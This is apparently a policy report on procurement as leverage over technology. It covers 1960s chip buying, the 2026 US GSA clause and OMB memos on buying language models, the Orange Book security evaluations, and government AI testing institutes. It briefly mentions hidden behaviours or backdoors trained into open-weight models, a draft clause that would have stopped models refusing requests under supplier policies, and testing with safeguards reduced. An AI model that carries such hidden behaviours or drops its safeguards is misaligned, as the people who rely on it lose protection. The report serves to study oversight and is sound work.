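Kilby invented his integrated circuit without government funding, while the Pentagon's own projects pursued other approaches. The Navy spent about $5 million on Tinkertoy, a way of stacking electronic parts into modules. By the time the project ended, new methods of making transistors had made it obsolete. The Army spent $26 million on a similar project called Micromodule. The Air Force hoped to grow blocks of material that could do the work of a whole circuit without containing separate parts, but it still gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract for Kilby's different idea.

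A 1977 MIT report, quoted by Slomovic, found that "substantially none of the major innovations in semiconductors" came directly from defence-sponsored projects. This is hard to reconcile with General Bernard Schriever's claim, in the Air Force's booklet, that the integrated circuit came partly from wise Pentagon policy. The MIT finding seems more reliable, since Schriever was praising his own organisation. But the government's more important contribution was buying the inventions, which the MIT finding barely addresses.

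The sceptics can also argue that demand would have come from elsewhere. Telephone companies needed better switches, and computers were becoming too complicated to build from separate parts. Slomovic thinks public money may have brought the industry forward by only a few years.

The learning curve gives a rough test of this. The government bought about three quarters of all the chips sold by the end of 1965. Without those purchases, the industry's cumulative output would have been about two doublings behind, and the average price in 1965 would have been around $14 instead of $8.33. The industry had actually reached $14 less than a year earlier, but this estimate assumes that private customers would have bought just as many chips at the higher prices. They would probably have bought fewer, so a delay of a few years seems about right, and that would have mattered a great deal to a country in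 an arms race.

Comparisons with other countries give some evidence that the government's role mattered. Britain and other European countries spent less on military electronics in the 1950s, put more of the money into research at government and university laboratories, and gave most of their contracts to established suppliers. Their chip industries fell behind. But procurement was not the only difference. In 1956 AT&T settled an American antitrust case by agreeing to license its transistor patents to anyone for very little, so new firms could enter without a patent fight. Japan later built a very strong chip industry with little military demand, although it could learn from American companies that had already brought prices down.

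People also remember successful purchases better than failed ones. Many histories of public procurement mention Minuteman and Apollo, but few mention Tinkertoy. If historians counted every time a government bought a new technology hoping to improve it, the success rate would probably look much lower.

### When a buyer can shape a technology

Five conditions seem to explain much of the difference between these cases. There are too few cases to establish a general rule, so the conditions are better used as a checklist.

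| Condition | Chips in the 1960s | Military chips in the 1980s | NASA cargo flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large share of demand | Nearly all of it at first | A small share | Nearly all cargo flights to the station, but a minority of commercial launches |
| Early timing | Before private demand | After a large private market existed | Before the new rockets flew |
| Requirements the buyer can test | Weight, power and failure rates | Speed and size | Milestones and safe deliveries |
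| Several suppliers | Yes, through the second-source rule | Yes, but some leading firms stayed out | Two, after one failed |
| Requirements useful to others | Yes, especially reliability | Partly, but restrictions discouraged reuse | Yes for Falcon 9, barely for Antares |

The timing of an order can matter more than its size. An order for a million chips in 1963 would have nearly tripled the total number the industry had ever made, but the same order at the end of 1968 would have added less than half a percent to that total.

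The last condition determines whether a buyer changes the whole market or only gets a special product. A missile and a hearing aid both need small circuits that use little power, but few civilian customers need a chip that can survive a nuclear explosion, so a company has little reason to redesign all its products to meet that need.

Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions. Several developers compete for government work, and hospitals and banks also want secure, reliable models. But developers had a huge commercial market before most agencies bought anything, and public customers provide only a small part of their revenue. Testing is also harder because there is no standard for a "safe" model as clear as the one engineers had for a failed chip. AI permits face the same problem. Governments would have more influence over products that few others buy, such as models for classified networks,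 but improvements made for those networks might not reach other users.

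## US federal rules for buying language models

Frontier developers earn only a small part of their revenue from public customers, but the US government sets detailed conditions on the language models it buys. White House memoranda set out what civilian agencies should demand, and the General Services Administration (GSA) uses a standard clause to turn many of those demands into contract terms. GSA drafted three versions of the clause in 2026. The first would have given every agency that buys through GSA much the same right that the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic.

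### The White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees how federal agencies spend money and manage their work. Its memoranda bind agencies, so they affect a developer only through the contracts that agencies write.

Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers how agencies use AI and sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who run it, and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't do this must stop using the system or get a waiver from its own chief AI officer. These rules cover the 445 high-impact uses agencies have reported.

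M-25-22 came out the same day and covers buying AI. It directs agencies to favour American AI, to stop suppliers from training on non-public government data without explicit consent, and to plan, before signing a contract, how they would leave the supplier.

OMB issued memo M-26-04 in December 2025 to carry out an executive order against what President Trump calls "woke AI". Agencies may buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. They must also get basic documents from the supplier, including its acceptable use policy and a model card or similar document that describes what the model can do and how the developer tested it. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

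The memoranda largely leave out national security systems, so the Pentagon could set its own policy on "any lawful use".

### The March draft

The law firm Alston & Bird notes that GSA meant the clause for its government-wide contracts. Companies must accept it to sell through those contracts.

GSA released the first draft of its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Under the draft, contractors would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The licence would have ended with the contract, which made it weaker than Fermilab's irrevocable licence. The draft would also have barred the AI from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would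 Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), this would have affected how far a developer could use filters and other guardrails that the law did not require.

The draft did not require developers to retrain a model or change its weights. An agency could have demanded that a developer switch off a filter, but refusals that came from training would have stayed. An agency and its supplier could also agree to change the licence for a particular order. A developer whose product an agency badly wanted might have used this to negotiate limits like Anthropic's back into the licence.

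Smaller companies faced a different problem, which Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* illustrates with a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for the AI developer behind its tool, although it had accepted that developer's terms with a click and could not negotiate them.

### How the clause changed

GSA published a revised clause for comment on 17 June and issued the final version on 28 September. Agencies had to start using it in new GSA solicitations on 19 October. The table relies on the March text and accounts of the later versions, especially the comparison by Mondaq (2026).

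| | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Any contract where a language model will process government data | Purchases where a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on the supplier's policies | The contract's purposes and scope of work | A licence to use the model |
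| Foreign components | Banned | Ban removed; screening based on the risk of foreign control | Use US systems as far as possible; disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Model must be truthful and neutral, with no partisan bias added through training or instructions | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
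| Ownership | Government owns its inputs, the outputs (including most logs) and custom work | Supplier keeps its own background data "in its original form" | Supplier also keeps improved versions of its existing products; outputs no longer include logs |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours of any confirmed or suspected incident | Within 72 hours, including incidents at other firms in the supply chain | Within 72 hours if an incident affects the model and may affect government data |

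The final clause still bans suppliers from using government data to train models for other customers unless the contract expressly allows it. GSA made an exception to its ownership of improvements for "general capability gains" that do not derive from government data or reveal it. An agency would struggle to check compliance because nobody can tell from a model's weights which documents improved it, so the ban depends mostly on the supplier's honesty and records.

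When a contract ends, the supplier must help the agency export its data in a standard format. The supplier must also delete the government's data and any custom version of the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This includes fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer instructs it in writing to keep them. The government owns custom work made for it, so an agency that paid for fine-tuning should decide well before the contract ends whether it wants a copy.

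Contractors must give 30 days' notice before they add or replace a model. If an outside developer decides to retire a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of the developer's notice and use its best efforts to provide the successor.

### Whether "any lawful use" survived

In June, GSA dropped the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals from its proposed clause (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The revised wording would let the government use a model only for the purposes of the contract and within its scope of work (quoted in Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026).

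The broader wording probably did not return in September. Legal 500 mentions only a licence to use the model, and Mondaq's list of notable changes since June doesn't include a broader licence. The phrase caused so much trouble in March that lawyers would have had good reason to report its return. This evidence is indirect, and only the licence paragraph of the final clause can settle the question.

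The final clause may keep a narrower version of "any lawful use", because it still overrides a supplier's commercial terms wherever they conflict. Suppose an agency orders a chatbot for screening benefit claims, and the developer's usage policy forbids this. If the final licence covers everything within the scope of work, as the June one did, the agency could argue that the policy doesn't apply. The developer would at least have known about the use before it accepted the order, whereas "any lawful use" would have required it to accept uses that nobody had thought of yet.

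### Who asked for the changes

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Most came too late to have caused the change to the licence, but many of the other changes match what commenters wanted.

Contractors mainly wanted a narrower scope. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June test of whether a model "processed" government data was ambiguous and too broad. A consultancy that used a chatbot to tidy its own notes on a government project might have had to comply. BSA, a software trade group, asked for a wider exception for commercial products. The final clause generally exempts both a contractor's internal tools and products in which the language model is incidental.

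Nvidia wanted subcontractors' duties to depend on whether they handle government data. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer. GSA adopted this approach and dropped a June scheme that assigned duties based on a company's role in the supply chain.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all had major objections to the June draft, and the possible exclusion of open-source AI was one of the main issues in the comments, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). PSC (2026), a group of government contractors, called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. These developers may have no contract with the firms that use their models.

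GSA partly accommodated these critics. Contractors no longer have to pass the rules on foreign control down to the makers of "fully open" models, those released with their code and training data as well as their weights. Apertus would probably qualify, but models released only as weights, such as Llama and Qwen, would not. The distinction makes some sense, because an outsider who has only the weights can't easily tell whether someone trained a hidden behaviour into the model. But it excludes most of the best free models, including ones that an agency could run on its own isolated machines.

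Civil liberties groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the unbiased AI principles. Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, said "Hallelujah" when GSA removed most of them, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). She considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. GSA could not drop it completely because the executive order still binds agencies.

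Tillipman also appears to have prompted a new definition in the clause. She had suggested protecting records created by the government's use of a model if they reveal how the government works, even if they do so only in combination. For example, if an immigration agency suddenly asked a model hundreds of questions about one town, each question might look harmless, but together they could reveal a planned raid. The final clause treats such patterns as "government usage context".

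### What critics still fear

The government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, doesn't know exactly what the phrase means and worries that officials could use it to reject a company whose model gives answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration with a political agenda could also interpret "objectivity" broadly. He still considers the final version a clear improvement because the shorter text gives officials less language to use in this way.

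GSA also strengthened the government's power to suspend use of a model. The June draft allowed suspension until the supplier fixed performance problems, whereas the final clause allows it at any time. This may change little in practice, because federal agencies can usually end a contract whenever they like. GSA also added a cap on what a supplier that loses a contract for cause must pay towards removing the model, set at 25% of the value of the affected order.

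Mondaq expects companies to keep objecting that the clause overrides their commercial terms. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, still sees several areas that could discourage firms from selling to the government. A small company that builds on another developer's model may depend on that developer to tell it about incidents and changes it has to report.

The clause could also change again quickly. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets the agency depart from its own regulations before completing formal rulemaking. A deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations (Koses 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Officers may also add new terms to existing contracts, but they must offer the contractor something in return. GSA has promised another round of public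 comment but has not given a date. Until then, a later administration could bring back the March licence with little more than a memo, although Congress could prevent this by putting the main terms into law.

### OneGov and the $1 models

GSA started a programme called OneGov in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies for the whole federal government. Agencies had often bought the same software separately and at different prices.

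That August, OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google soon charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini. The companies charged these nominal fees to get officials used to their products, and probably also to win goodwill from an administration that was writing AI policy.

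Later agreements moved towards discounts on usage. An agency with a 20% discount still pays ten times as much if its staff use the model ten times as often, whereas under a $1 deal the supplier bore the cost of the extra use.

A nearly free product gives the government little bargaining power, because a customer who pays $1 can't threaten to withhold payment and will find it awkward to demand three years of support for an old version or an expensive safety test. Staff also build their work around the tool during the cheap year, which makes it harder to leave when the price rises. Smaller competitors may never get a trial, because they can't afford to give their products away.

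However, several companies made similar offers at about the same time, so agencies could compare their models for almost nothing. An agency that has spent $1 also has no large investment to protect. The offers probably did little harm to agencies that tried more than one model and kept their own prompts and test questions. They are more worrying for an agency that gave all its staff the same assistant and planned its budget around the introductory price.

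In October 2026, GSA extended its agreement with Anthropic, weeks after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's power to exclude the company as a supply chain risk. The extension was legal because a California court had blocked Trump's wider ban. But suppliers have less reason to fear exclusion by one part of the government when another part keeps buying from them.

### How much federal money matters to Anthropic

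Government purchases made up 94% of chip sales in 1963. A rough calculation shows how different the position is for frontier AI.

Press reports put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised revenue usually means one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Neither figure is audited, and the second came from an unnamed source.

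The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Total federal spending on AI is less certain. Researchers at the Brookings Institution found that agencies had committed about $675 million under AI contracts by August 2023. That figure is old and covers many kinds of AI, so the table also includes a simple estimate of the cost of buying a $20 monthly subscription for each of about 2 million civilian federal employees.

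| Federal spending | Amount | Share of $9 billion | Share of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract, at its ceiling, per year | $100 million | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| Subscriptions for 2 million employees, per year | $480 million | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| All federal AI commitments found by Brookings | $675 million | 7.5% | 1.0% |

Even if all of that federal AI spending had gone to Anthropic, it would have equalled about 1% of the company's annualised revenue in mid-2026. On these figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $56 billion in seven months, an average daily increase larger than the Pentagon contract's annual value. The government would have to spend $6.5 billion a year with Anthropic to provide a tenth of its revenue.

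The federal share is uncertain because spending has surely grown since 2023 and agencies also buy Claude through cloud companies and contractors. But unless the estimate is too low by a factor of ten or more, Anthropic could afford to lose the government as a customer. Google, which has a much larger business outside AI, probably could too.

### Other sources of leverage

The government has influence over AI developers that doesn't depend on what it pays them:

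- **Exclusion.** The business that Anthropic feared losing because of the Pentagon's measures and Trump's ban was worth many times its contract.
- **Official approval.** A product that has passed the government's security review for cloud services, known as FedRAMP, may find it easier to win over a bank or a hospital.
- **Export controls and pressure over releases.** The government used both in June 2026, on companies that sold it very little.
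- **Things money can't easily buy.** Agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, and developers need some of it to test and protect their models.
- **Future rules.** A company that expects Congress to regulate it has a reason to show that it cooperates.

The government holds most of these powers as a regulator, and using them to win a contract dispute can look like punishment. Official approval and shared knowledge suit a buyer better, because a developer gains something by cooperating and can still refuse.

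The government could also get more from its existing purchases by acting as one customer. If each agency asked for a different safety report, a developer might refuse them all, but a single request through OneGov would be much easier to meet. The GSA clause takes this approach to data protection.

### What the rules require on safety

The final clause lets the government test a model for safety with its own benchmarks and suspend it at any time. MeriTalk reports that a supplier must provide reasonable ways for people to oversee the model and intervene. If a model works through several steps, such as searching for documents, the agency must be able to see a summary of the steps the system recorded, though the summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning.

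A supplier also has seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards. GSA was right to require this, but an agency could use a less safe model for a week before hearing about the change. Requiring three days' notice before the change, except in emergencies, would protect agencies better.

Most of the clause is about protecting government data. Even the March draft, the broadest on most points, did not require a developer to show that its model had passed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons. It also set no minimum safety standard and required no independent evaluation. The published accounts of the final clause do not mention any such requirements either.

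The reporting rule has a similar gap. A contractor must report an incident that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. If a criminal used the same model that an agency uses, through a commercial account, to help attack a hospital, the agency's data would be unaffected. The contractor would probably not have to report the attack under this rule, even though an agency about to give the model more access to its systems would want to know about it.

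M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, which fills part of the gap. These tests check how a model performs in a particular use, such as whether it treats benefit claims fairly. They would not usually reveal that the model could also help someone break into computers, and few agencies have the staff to check for this.

### The EU's model clauses

The European Union has model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. One version is for systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for other systems. Buyers can adapt the clauses and attach them to a contract, but don't have to use them.

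Under the full version, the supplier must run a risk management process throughout the contract. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before delivery. The clauses also cover training data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and they allow the buyer to audit the supplier. The rest of the contract covers payment, liability and most intellectual property terms.

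The EU clauses are stronger on safety evidence, while GSA's clause is stronger on data ownership and notice of changes. GSA's clause is mandatory for the purchases it covers, so it may have more effect. A European city that asked a frontier developer for the full EU terms might be offered only the developer's standard terms. The EU clauses also focus on what a system is meant to do, so they fit a tool for sorting job applications better than a general model with thousands of uses.

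### A clause that asks for safety evidence

GSA could borrow the European idea that the supplier must provide evidence before delivery, and apply it to the model itself. A short clause might require the contractor to do the following:

1. Before award, and before each major new version goes into use, provide the results of tests for named dangerous capabilities. The tests must cover the version that the agency will receive, with its safeguards on and off.
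2. Include a report from an evaluator that the developer does not own or control, which may be a government body.
3. List the known failures that matter for the agency's intended use, with the conditions in which they occur.
4. Report serious safety incidents involving the same model within 72 hours, even if they happened to another customer.
5. Keep the previous version available for 90 days if the agency rejects the new one on safety grounds.

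The first two items would cost a frontier developer little if it already does such tests, and it could send the same report to every agency. They would cost a small company that builds on someone else's model much more, so GSA should let such a company pass on the developer's report. The agency would need to keep the results confidential, since details of how a model fails could help an attacker.

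A developer might object most to the fourth item, because other customers expect confidentiality too, but it could describe what happened without naming the customer. It might reasonably refuse the fifth item if the new version fixes a serious security flaw.

The clause requires evidence but sets no pass mark, so an agency could read a worrying report and still buy the model, perhaps because the price was $1. But officials would have to make that choice knowingly, and auditors could later ask why. Banks and hospitals might want the same reports, so the requirement could spread beyond government more easily than a rule written only for federal data.

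Federal sales make up perhaps 1% of developers' revenue, so GSA can't expect developers to redesign their models for it. Asking for documents that they mostly already have is far more realistic. These documents would be less useful if every developer chose its own tests, because an agency could not compare the results. Agencies would need a common standard and someone with enough expertise to apply it.

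## The Orange Book: security evaluation of commercial computers

In August 1983 the US Defense Department published *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a common standard for the security of commercial computers. People called it the Orange Book because of its orange cover, and government evaluators applied it for the next 15 years.

Agencies used to protect secrets on a computer by locking the machine in a vault. This stopped being enough in the 1960s, when many people began using one computer at the same time from separate terminals. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which by 1970 wanted to keep details of a few classified flights on a computer that people without security clearances would also use. A panel of experts had just concluded that no existing technology could do this safely.

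For most of the 1970s the Pentagon paid for research on its own secure systems, but its most ambitious project lost its funding in 1976. Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, then helped change the strategy so that companies would build security into their ordinary products and the government would grade the results. In 1981 the Pentagon set up a centre for this at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation*, a guide for vendors, the centre wanted trusted products to be available to any organisation with important data to protect.

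### What the classes required

The Department of Defense (1985) reissued the Orange Book as a formal standard with a few changes. It had seven classes, from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). The counts in the table come from Lipner's figures and include repeat evaluations of some products.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class | Not counted |
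| C1 | Users can protect their files from each other | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability and records of use | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels, with rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A clearly structured design and a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the security rules | 4 |

To reach C2, a system had to identify each user, normally with a password, and let people decide which individual users could open their files. It had to record who did what, so that an administrator could investigate later. It also had to clear storage before reusing it, so that a new file never contained data from someone else's deleted one.

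At B1, the middle class, users no longer had final control over access to files. The system gave every file a label such as Secret, gave every user a clearance, and stopped users from reading anything above their clearance. It also stopped a program that had read secret data from writing to a less secret file, because a program can contain hidden instructions. If an analyst with a Top Secret clearance ran a borrowed program that secretly tried to copy her files into an unclassified folder, the system would block it.

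A1 required the same security features as B3, but much stronger evidence that they worked. The vendor had to write the design in mathematical notation and use approved software to help prove that the design obeyed the rules. The vendor also had to look for "covert channels", which are ways to leak information without breaking any rule. For example, a program with access to secrets could open and close a file in a pattern that another program could detect, passing on a secret one bit at a time.

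The proof covered the design but not the code. Some specialists thought this made it almost worthless, because the running program might not follow the design. Others replied that the vendor would have moved on to a later version before a complete proof could be finished.

### How an evaluation worked

The evaluators worked for NSA or for government-funded nonprofit research centres. Like the government staff who test frontier AI models today, they judged privately owned products. NSA did not charge vendors for the evaluators' time, but vendors had to pay for their own staff and paperwork.

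A vendor first asked NSA to evaluate a product at a particular class. In the pre-evaluation stage, NSA decided whether the product was a serious candidate and told the vendor what was missing. The vendor then handed over its manuals, design documents and test results. A team studied them, tested the product and wrote a report, which it had to defend before a Technical Review Board of experienced evaluators. If the product passed, NSA added it to the Evaluated Products List.

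A rating applied only to the product. According to NSA's *TPEP Procedures*, other officials were responsible for deciding whether the product suited a particular setting. An agency could therefore buy a C2 system and still run it badly.

The evaluators did not always give vendors the rating they wanted. IBM expected a C2 rating for RACF, a security product for its mainframes, but got only C1 in 1984, apparently because RACF did not clear old data out of new files. IBM's engineers thought fixing this would slow the system too much. A competing product that did clear old data got C2 at about the same time.

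Other disputes came from vague wording. The drafters had worked together for years and knew what they meant by phrases such as "named objects", but other people had to apply them. Evaluators and vendors argued over interpretation in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

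Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little at those levels. Vendors hired people to write documents that their own programmers never used. Lipner worked on the vendors' side for part of this period, and his account is rather sympathetic to them. The evaluators could reasonably answer that they needed the documents to understand the systems they were grading.

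### Time and updates

Evaluations could take years. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Evaluations for lower ratings could be slow too. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996 but didn't get a C2 rating for it until December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale.

The length of an evaluation mattered because the rating applied only to one exact version. While the evaluators studied that version, the vendor was fixing bugs, adding features and supporting new hardware. A customer who insisted on the rated version might have to buy an old product, perhaps without the latest security fixes.

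NSA responded with the Rating Maintenance Phase (RAMP). NSA's *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document* (1995) dates the first version to June 1989. Under RAMP, the vendor analysed how each change affected security and recorded its analysis. NSA checked that the vendor had followed the procedure and then extended the rating to the new release. The National Computer Security Center's *Rating Maintenance Phase Program* made RAMP compulsory for new evaluations at C1, C2 and B1. The centre could end the arrangement if a product changed too much, and the vendor would then need another full evaluation.

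RAMP was a sensible compromise, but it left much of the judging of changes to the vendors who made them. Networks were also excluded at first, although they were becoming the normal way to use computers. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly for standalone machines. As late as 1996, the C2 rating for Windows NT depended on running it without a network connection and with the floppy drive disabled, which few offices could do.

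### "C2 by '92"

The NSA had expected vendors to get C2 ratings quickly and then move up to higher ones. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. The government had meanwhile settled for a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92".

The slogan came from the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, issued in July 1987 by NTISSC, a government committee on information security. The policy gave executive agencies and their contractors five years to provide C2-level protection on shared systems that held classified or sensitive information, if some users were not allowed to see all of it. The committee only encouraged private companies to do the same.

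Vendors completed 10 evaluations from 1984 to 1987, 20 from 1988 to 1992 and 46 from 1993 to 1998. The policy probably contributed to this growth, but most of the evaluations came after the deadline. Vendors had completed only 30 by the end of 1992, counting all classes and repeat evaluations.

It is unclear how many agencies met the deadline. Lipner thinks the policy worked mostly by default, because the main vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2 and agencies would have struggled to buy anything else. This would have put C2 features on many government computers, but administrators may not have turned them on or read the records.

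Enforcement looks weaker for the higher classes, which the policy didn't require. One person who worked in the market recalled that agencies would ask for strong security in a tender and then waive or weaken the requirement. An official choosing between a secure but dated system and a cheaper, faster one had good reasons to relax the requirement.

### The system that Digital cancelled

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest American computer companies, spent most of the 1980s on an A1 system for its VAX computers. It conceived the project in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984. To keep out saboteurs, developers worked on a machine inside a locked cage in a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network.

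Full testing by outside customers began only in late 1989. The system worked well, and the team was confident it could earn an A1 rating. But the VAX models it ran on were by then slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard office network. Many customers were also replacing large shared computers with individual workstations.

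Digital cancelled the system in 1990, before it had sold any. Lipner, the manager responsible, concluded that sales would never repay the cost of updating the product. US export controls would also have obstructed sales, even to close NATO allies. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers.

Honeywell's experience suggests that Lipner was right. Its SCOMP was the first system to reach A1, and the original version sold fewer than 30 copies. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company dropped the extra proofs.

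### The Common Criteria and private laboratories

The NSA accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own schemes. An American company that wanted to sell to European governments might need two evaluations. *Common Criteria Certification*, a British government brochure, lists the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands as the countries that merged their standards into the Common Criteria. The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book around 1999. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

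The Common Criteria separate what a product does from how thoroughly it has been checked, so a simple device with one security function can get a demanding evaluation without the long list of features that A1 required.

The vendor now hires a private laboratory to do the evaluation. A government body in each participating country approves the laboratories, reviews their reports and issues the certificates. This should be faster than relying on one government team, since a vendor can go to another laboratory if the first is busy. But it doesn't necessarily make each evaluation shorter. Lipner says that in the early years, vendors still had to produce extensive design documents and deal with frequent official reinterpretations of the rules.

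A laboratory that the vendor pays also has a conflict of interest. If it is stricter than its competitors, vendors can take their next product elsewhere. Government reviewers limit this problem, but they mostly see what the laboratory chose to write down, so careless testing is harder for them to spot than a missing document. NSA's evaluators had the opposite incentive, because they lost nothing when a product was late and could always ask for one more document.

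Updates remained a problem under the Common Criteria. Its *Assurance Continuity* (2012) treats a certified product with bug fixes as a changed product, which the original certificate doesn't automatically cover. Customers may therefore lose the certification if they install an urgent security fix, or stay exposed to a known attack if they don't.

A vendor that makes small changes can submit an analysis of their effect instead of repeating the whole evaluation. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024) offers this as an alternative to "detailed and costly re-evaluation". The method is much like RAMP and also relies on the vendor to describe its changes honestly.

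Evaluators have since moved away from studying whole products. In 2014 the American branch of the Common Criteria stated that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and it now prefers fixed tests of particular features. ND-iTC, an international group of companies, governments and laboratories, publishes such tests for network devices so that different laboratories get comparable results. Fixed tests also leave a laboratory less room to please its client, though they may miss a weakness that nobody thought to test for.

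The *Vendor Security Assessment* from NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, goes further. It advises telecoms companies not to rely only on a vendor's documents, and recommends spot checks and evidence from the product itself. It also warns that vendors often make different versions for different regions, so a test in one country may reveal little about the equipment installed in another.

### What the scheme achieved

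Individual logins, control over who can open a file, and records of use are now standard in commercial operating systems. The Orange Book probably helped spread them, since most major vendors sought a C2 rating. But some systems had passwords and file permissions long before 1983, and Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added the rest anyway.

The scheme mostly failed at its main goal, a wide choice of highly secure systems. Lipner could find only one system from the high classes still on sale in 2014, an updated SCOMP. The ratings were also a poor guide to real security. When independent researchers began looking for flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than others.

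Slow evaluation explains part of this. It raised costs and left buyers with old products, which reduced sales and discouraged vendors from trying again. But it can't fully explain what happened in the high classes, because SCOMP passed and still hardly sold. Digital's product was out of date before NSA finished evaluating it, mainly because systems at this level took so long to build.

Weak government demand is therefore the better explanation. Agencies said they needed highly secure systems, but no general policy required them to buy any, and they often bought cheaper systems instead. A firm order for several hundred A1 systems might have kept Digital in the business, much as missile orders had supported the first chipmakers.

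Stricter enforcement would not have been enough to make the scheme work, though. An agency that followed "C2 by '92" perfectly would still have bought products that attackers could break into. Private customers, who bought most computers, had little use for the military's secrecy labels. A bank cares more about preventing unauthorized changes to account balances than about sorting its files into Secret and Top Secret. Even military users struggled with the labels. The Naval Research Laboratory studied an email system that followed these rules and found it almost unusable.

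## Government testing of frontier AI models

Officials usually have weeks to test a frontier AI model, whereas the Orange Book's evaluators could spend years on one version of one product. The developer can also stop cooperating at any time. The two best-known government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain.

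### Two institutes without legal powers

Both bodies date from November 2023. The Biden administration set up the American one as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and told it to focus on competitiveness and foreign threats. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities and looking for backdoors in foreign models.

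In autumn 2026 the agency became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, adopting President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence." Its agreements with developers predate the change and use the older name.

No statute gives either institute the power to demand a model. Each depends on developers who choose to cooperate.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
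| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Legal basis | Executive action and voluntary agreements | Ministerial decision and voluntary agreements |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About £66 million |
| Staff | Few, with help from other agencies | More than 100 technical staff |
| Top pay for technical work | Just under $200,000 on the ordinary federal scale | About £145,000 |
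| Computing power | No public figure | Priority use of national research supercomputers |
| Access to models | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Before and after release, on terms that vary by developer |

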